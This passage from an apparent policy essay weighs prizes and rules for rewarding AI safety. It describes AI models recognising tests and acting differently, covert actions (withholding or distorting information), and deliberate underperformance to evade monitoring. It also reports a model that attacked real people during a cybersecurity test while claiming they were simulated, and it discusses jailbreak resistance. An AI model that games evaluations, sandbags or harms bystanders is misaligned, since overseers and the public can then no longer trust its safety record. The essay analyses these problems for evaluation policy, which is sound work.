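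Rehse, Valet and Walter argue that a measure need only be robust, not perfect, since investors have put billions into AI based on imperfect measures of capability. They hope milestones will show how to make safety improve as predictably as capability does with more data and computing power. But an investor who trusts a bad capability measure loses money when customers reject the product, whereas the harm from a bad safety measure may fall on other people and go unnoticed for years. Ren and colleagues also found that many safety scores already rise predictably with computing power, so rewards are least needed for improving those scores.

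### Models that recognise a test

Independent testers cannot prevent a model from working out that it is being tested. In a 2025 study, reported in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, nine models classified transcripts as tests or real use. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1, the best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents. The models labeled transcripts as tests too often.

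AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and may behave the same either way. But the finding makes a test with no observed misconduct much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a regulator runs 1,000 tests and sees no misconduct. If every run resembled real use, the regulator could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.3%. If the only runs that resembled real use were the 4% in which the model did not consider the possibility, the regulator would have just 40 useful runs and could only conclude that the rate was below about 7%. It would need 25,000 tests to get 1,000 such runs.

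An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, shows how this could affect a prize. They trained models to follow rules against covert actions, meaning the deliberate withholding or distortion of relevant information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions in one model fell from 13% of cases to 0.4%, which would easily have met a prize milestone of 1%. But The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions rose when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from the model's written reasoning, and fell when they added such signs. The training also made the models mention more explicitly that they might be in a test. An unknown share of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory.

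Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In November 2026 OpenAI researchers compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding work (Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026)). All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Success depended on what a model thought the test was for. When models guessed the purpose correctly, they succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When they thought it was a test of resisting malicious instructions, they succeeded in only 22.8%, perhaps because they treated the warning itself as a trick.

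Gaps of such different sizes make a fixed threshold unreliable. Suppose model A respects warnings 50% of the time in the test and 62% in real use, while the figures for model B are 45% and 80%. A required score of 48% would pass A and fail B, although B respects them more often in real use. Across the six models, those with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so OpenAI still considers the test useful for comparing models. A prize for the best of several entrants may therefore be less affected by this problem than a legal minimum, though six models are too few to be sure.

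Tests for dangerous capabilities raise a further difficulty because a low score suggests that the model is safe. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report warns that a model could deliberately underperform to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Evaluators would then have trouble telling a model that cannot help with a biological weapon from one that is hiding its ability to do so.

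Evaluators could try to correct the scores by finding out when a model suspects a test and how that changes its behaviour. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal computations and found that test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of one recent model's audit transcripts, up from 36% for another. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse. Reading what models write while they reason is a simpler method, but it may be becoming less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

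Failures may be more informative than passes. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, a model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the situation was rerun in simulation, the model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real. A regulator could follow that advice by holding back a model that fails until the developer explains why, without treating a pass as proof of safety. The developer should be allowed to explain because a model may fail by misreading the test, as OpenAI's results suggest.

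Tests also go out of date, because newer models may detect that a setting is artificial when earlier models did not. Developers need to know the criteria years ahead to invest, but publishing a test that early gives them time to train for it and makes later models more likely to recognise it. An organiser could commit in advance to the property it will measure, the amount of testing and the reward, while keeping the tasks secret and replacing them regularly. Developers would then have to trust the organiser not to make the tasks harder just before it had to pay.

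### Which goals suit which policy

Factual accuracy is fairly easy to score when the questions have known answers. Companies already compete on it, so a prize for it is less necessary than for most goals. A funder that still wanted to offer one could reward only the improvement beyond what a model's capability predicts. If models of similar capability make false statements in 4% of answers and an entrant makes them in 1%, the reward would be based on the difference of three percentage points. A legal minimum for accuracy could make sense for uses such as medical advice, where mistakes are harmful and customers cannot easily spot them.

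Resistance to known attacks is a better candidate for public support, because it can be scored and does not simply rise with capability. AISI's testers measured how long they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, though every system remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). A rule could require all leading models to resist jailbreaking for as long as the best ones do today, and a prize could go to the first developer whose model withstands 100 hours. Both would need regular updates as attackers improve and would not cover attacks nobody has thought of.

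Verified software offers the firmest basis for payment. A programmer states a property, such as that a program never reads files outside its own folder, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code has it. A funder could offer a prize or purchase commitment for a verified sandbox and pay as soon as the proof passed. But the proof covers only the stated property. In one of the 2026 incidents, a setup error connected Claude to the real internet, and a proof about the sandbox's code would have caught that mistake only if the property had included the network connection. No one can yet write "has no harmful intentions" as a property to prove.

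No existing measure of hidden intentions, corrigibility or the overall risk of catastrophe is good enough to decide a large payment or a legal approval. Grants, including grants for research on measurement, suit these problems better because a grant-maker can judge a proposal without defining success in advance. Rules can still require companies to test with the best methods available, give outsiders access and report incidents. But if no test can prove safety, a rule that requires proof amounts to a ban until somebody invents one. Russell and others who want companies to prove that superintelligent systems are safe may accept that result, but the regulator would probably face heavy pressure to approve a weaker test.

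A model's conduct after release could supplement the tests. In OpenAI's comparison, the models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. A funder could therefore pay half of a prize when a model passes the tests and the rest after a year of acceptable conduct in real use. This would work best for common failures, such as ignoring a warning. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations might not appear during the year. The developer would also control most of the records.
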